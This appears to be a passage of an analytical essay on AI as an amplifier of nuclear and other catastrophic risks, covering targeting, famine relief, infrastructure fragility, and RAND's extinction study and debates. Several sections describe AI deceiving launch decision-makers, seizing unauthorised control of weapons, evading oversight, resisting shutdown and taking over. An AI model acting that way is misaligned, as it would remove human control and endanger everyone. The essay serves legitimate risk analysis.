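If AI narrowed the search to 10 km, ten warheads would be enough. Fewer explosions would mean fewer civilian deaths and less fallout.

If AI helped an attacker locate targets more precisely, the attacker could need fewer warheads to destroy them. But it might use the spare warheads on other targets, including new ones that AI identified. A first strike that needs fewer weapons is also more tempting. More precise targeting does little to protect civilians when the target is inside a city.

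AI would affect ecosystems mainly by changing how many cities burn in a nuclear war, but it could also do further damage afterwards. Willis and colleagues warn that an AI system told to maximise farm output might speed up deforestation if its goal assigned no value to forests. A government facing famine might well set such a goal.

### Food and relief

There is some evidence that AI can direct aid to the people who need it. In 2020 Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose which poor people would get emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. The gain was useful but modest, and the scheme relied on a working phone network and shops with food to sell.

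After a nuclear war, AI could also help governments forecast harvests and choose crops for a colder climate. But AI systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Willis and colleagues give the example of face-recognition software trained on Eastern Europeans, which worked well for them but poorly for other groups. No harvest record includes a year in which the world's cropland suddenly cooled by several degrees, so a program trained on past harvests could give wrong forecasts with high confidence when people most needed accurate ones.

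A badly chosen goal could also misdirect relief. If officials rewarded a program for the tonnes of grain it delivered, it might favour towns near undamaged roads over the hungriest districts. AI would probably help most after a regional war, when the number of deaths would depend mainly on who received food.

### Power, money and government

AI could make a war more disruptive if essential systems could no longer work without it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI needs steady power and fast connections, so an attack on the grid could also disable the software that officials use to understand the attack. Many data centres have diesel generators, but these would help only until the fuel ran out. If civilians and the armed forces relied on the same commercial provider, it might be unclear who would get the remaining computing power.

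Software failures that didn't involve modern AI give some idea of the danger. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Engineers could repair the machines because the electricity was still on. Willis and colleagues think that whether AI failures grow into a global catastrophe will depend more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are than on how capable the AI is.

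People might also forget how to manage without AI. In a 2025 observational study, Polish doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28 percent of bowel examinations before they had begun using AI for this task, and in 22 percent afterwards. Because the study was observational, something else may have caused part of the decline. If tax officials and grid operators lose skills in the same way, a country could keep its staff and paper records after an attack and still struggle to run a ration office by hand.

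AI could reduce people's control over their lives even if it kept working. Willis and colleagues note that when algorithms decide who gets a job or parole, the people affected often can't find out why or challenge the result. A survivor refused a ration card by an algorithm could be in the same position, with much more to lose.

### How a war could set AI back

Factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A war between the United States and China could stop production for years. Existing chips would gradually wear out, and if a tenth of them failed each year without being replaced, half would be gone in less than seven years. The engineers who design chips and train models would also be hard to replace.

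Copies of trained AI models would probably survive in many places, and small models can run on a laptop. They could give survivors medical and technical advice without an internet connection, but some of it would be wrong. Willis and colleagues describe a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A judge could look up those cases, but a nurse without a pharmacy manual might have no way to check a dose.

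The sum of expected deaths leaves out these losses. It also leaves out any benefit if a nuclear war delayed dangerous kinds of AI, though the deaths would make war a terrible way to get that delay.

### What the amplifier argument makes easier

The argument's main advantage is that it links a vague danger to harms that researchers have studied for decades. Someone who claims that AI in early warning makes war likelier can estimate what is at stake and compare it with the lives AI might save in a famine. The argument also gives specialists in nuclear weapons and in AI a reason to work together. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that governments can't deal with weapons of mass destruction and military AI separately.

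Treating AI as an amplifier of nuclear risk leaves open how much of the harm to attribute to AI. If a false alarm from an AI system starts a nuclear war, removing either the false alarm or the warheads would have prevented every death. Analysts could reasonably attribute all the deaths to AI or all of them to nuclear weapons, but adding the two totals would count the same people twice.

Willis and colleagues only partly apply their own argument. They mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the paths from AI to catastrophe are so uncertain. But for nuclear war they recommend stockpiles of food and medical supplies and plans to keep the government working, which would help just as much if AI had contributed to starting the war.

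### Dangers that need no nuclear war

Critics object that an assessment built around existing threats can miss new ones. In a book chapter, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke ask whether military AI could be a global catastrophic risk in itself as well as contribute to one. Besides nuclear weapons, they consider swarms of autonomous weapons that kill people directly, though they also discuss barriers and disincentives to using such swarms. MacAskill lists further dangers that require no nuclear explosion, including AI systems that overpower humanity and a small group that uses AI to seize lasting power.

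AI could be dangerous without having a physical effect of its own, just as a general's order can start a war if soldiers obey it. The Federation of American Scientists compares a capable AI system with broad access to computers and equipment to an untrustworthy employee who already has the passwords. If such a system pursued its own aims, it would be a threat itself, not just a weakness that someone else could exploit.

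Willis and colleagues considered a takeover by AI, but found no compelling evidence that one could happen in the next 30 years. They complained that its proponents rarely explain what a superhuman system would do to cause a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to answer this kind of objection by mapping the causal steps in several broad classes of AI catastrophe. These maps make the scenarios easier to criticise, but they don't show how likely any step is.

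Two contributors to the RAND assessment describe the danger differently. According to The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, Benjamin Boudreaux thinks AI's existential risk includes a future in which people survive but no longer do anything meaningful or feel connected to one another. That would be an extreme loss of human capability without a war. Edward Geist, an expert on nuclear strategy, was unsure how serious the risks of AI are.

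Treating AI like a nuclear weapon can also mislead. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* argues that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It offers nuclear winter as a better comparison. The amplifier argument avoids part of this mistake because it allows for AI causing harm gradually and through other systems.

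### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published a separate study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

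The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the three routes to nuclear use that a RAND team examined. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found "no plausible way" for any of these to end in extinction. Even if AI launched every warhead at the places with the most flammable material, the combined explosions, fallout and smoke would probably leave some people alive.

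This result supports the amplifier argument in the case of nuclear war, because a warhead does the same damage whoever or whatever launches it. An AI might choose different targets than a general would, but the team allowed for that by considering the places that would burn most.

The team could not, however, rule out extinction from engineered diseases, and it concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. To kill everyone by any method, AI would need to have that aim, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The last condition is hard to meet, since power stations and data centres would probably shut down as society collapsed.

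The study also considered how threats could combine. To cause extinction, a disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. The weapons would amplify a danger that began with AI. Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, and this is one reason to do so even if they could not cause extinction alone. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people would give up too many benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

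*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI system would not have to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, or kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the population. The reply argues that an AI in control would then have unlimited time to kill the rest.

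The reply is right that the study does not show whether AI could take control. The Dutch example is less convincing, because the German army had already invaded and could enforce the surrender, whereas an AI system would need people or robots to enforce one. The reply also points out that the full RAND report describes deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear weapons as serious risks, though unlikely to lead to extinction.

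### Assessments in 2026

The 2024 assessment drew on research from when GPT-4 was still a leading model. By May 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the best systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help people plan multi-step projects. A judgment about the next 30 years based on 2024 evidence therefore needs updating.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government published in February, found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. For that to change, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The article, published in September, also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously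 and maliciously. The report's finding concerns the systems of early 2026 and does not rule out a serious risk from later ones.

RAND researchers have also begun to treat loss of control as a separate harm. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists it alongside cyberattacks and the misuse of biological weapons. The researchers asked 24 American experts which laws and policies would best reduce these harms. The list reflects growing concern but is not evidence that any of the harms is likely.

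Some people who build AI are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Nuclear and other experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 0.55 percent for extinction from nuclear war by 2100. If Hubinger is right, the amplifier argument leaves out most of the danger from AI, which is unrelated to nuclear war. But his figure is one person's judgment. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, which Willis and colleagues cite, the median estimate for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from AI was 5 percent.

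Governments may have to act before they have better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves faster than researchers can study its effects, so early rules may be misdirected and late ones may fail to prevent irreversible harm. Testing AI before armed forces rely on it, and limiting its access to critical systems, would make both a mistaken nuclear launch and a loss of control of AI less likely, so these precautions are worthwhile whichever danger is greater. Food reserves would save lives after a nuclear war but would not help anyone regain control of an AI system.
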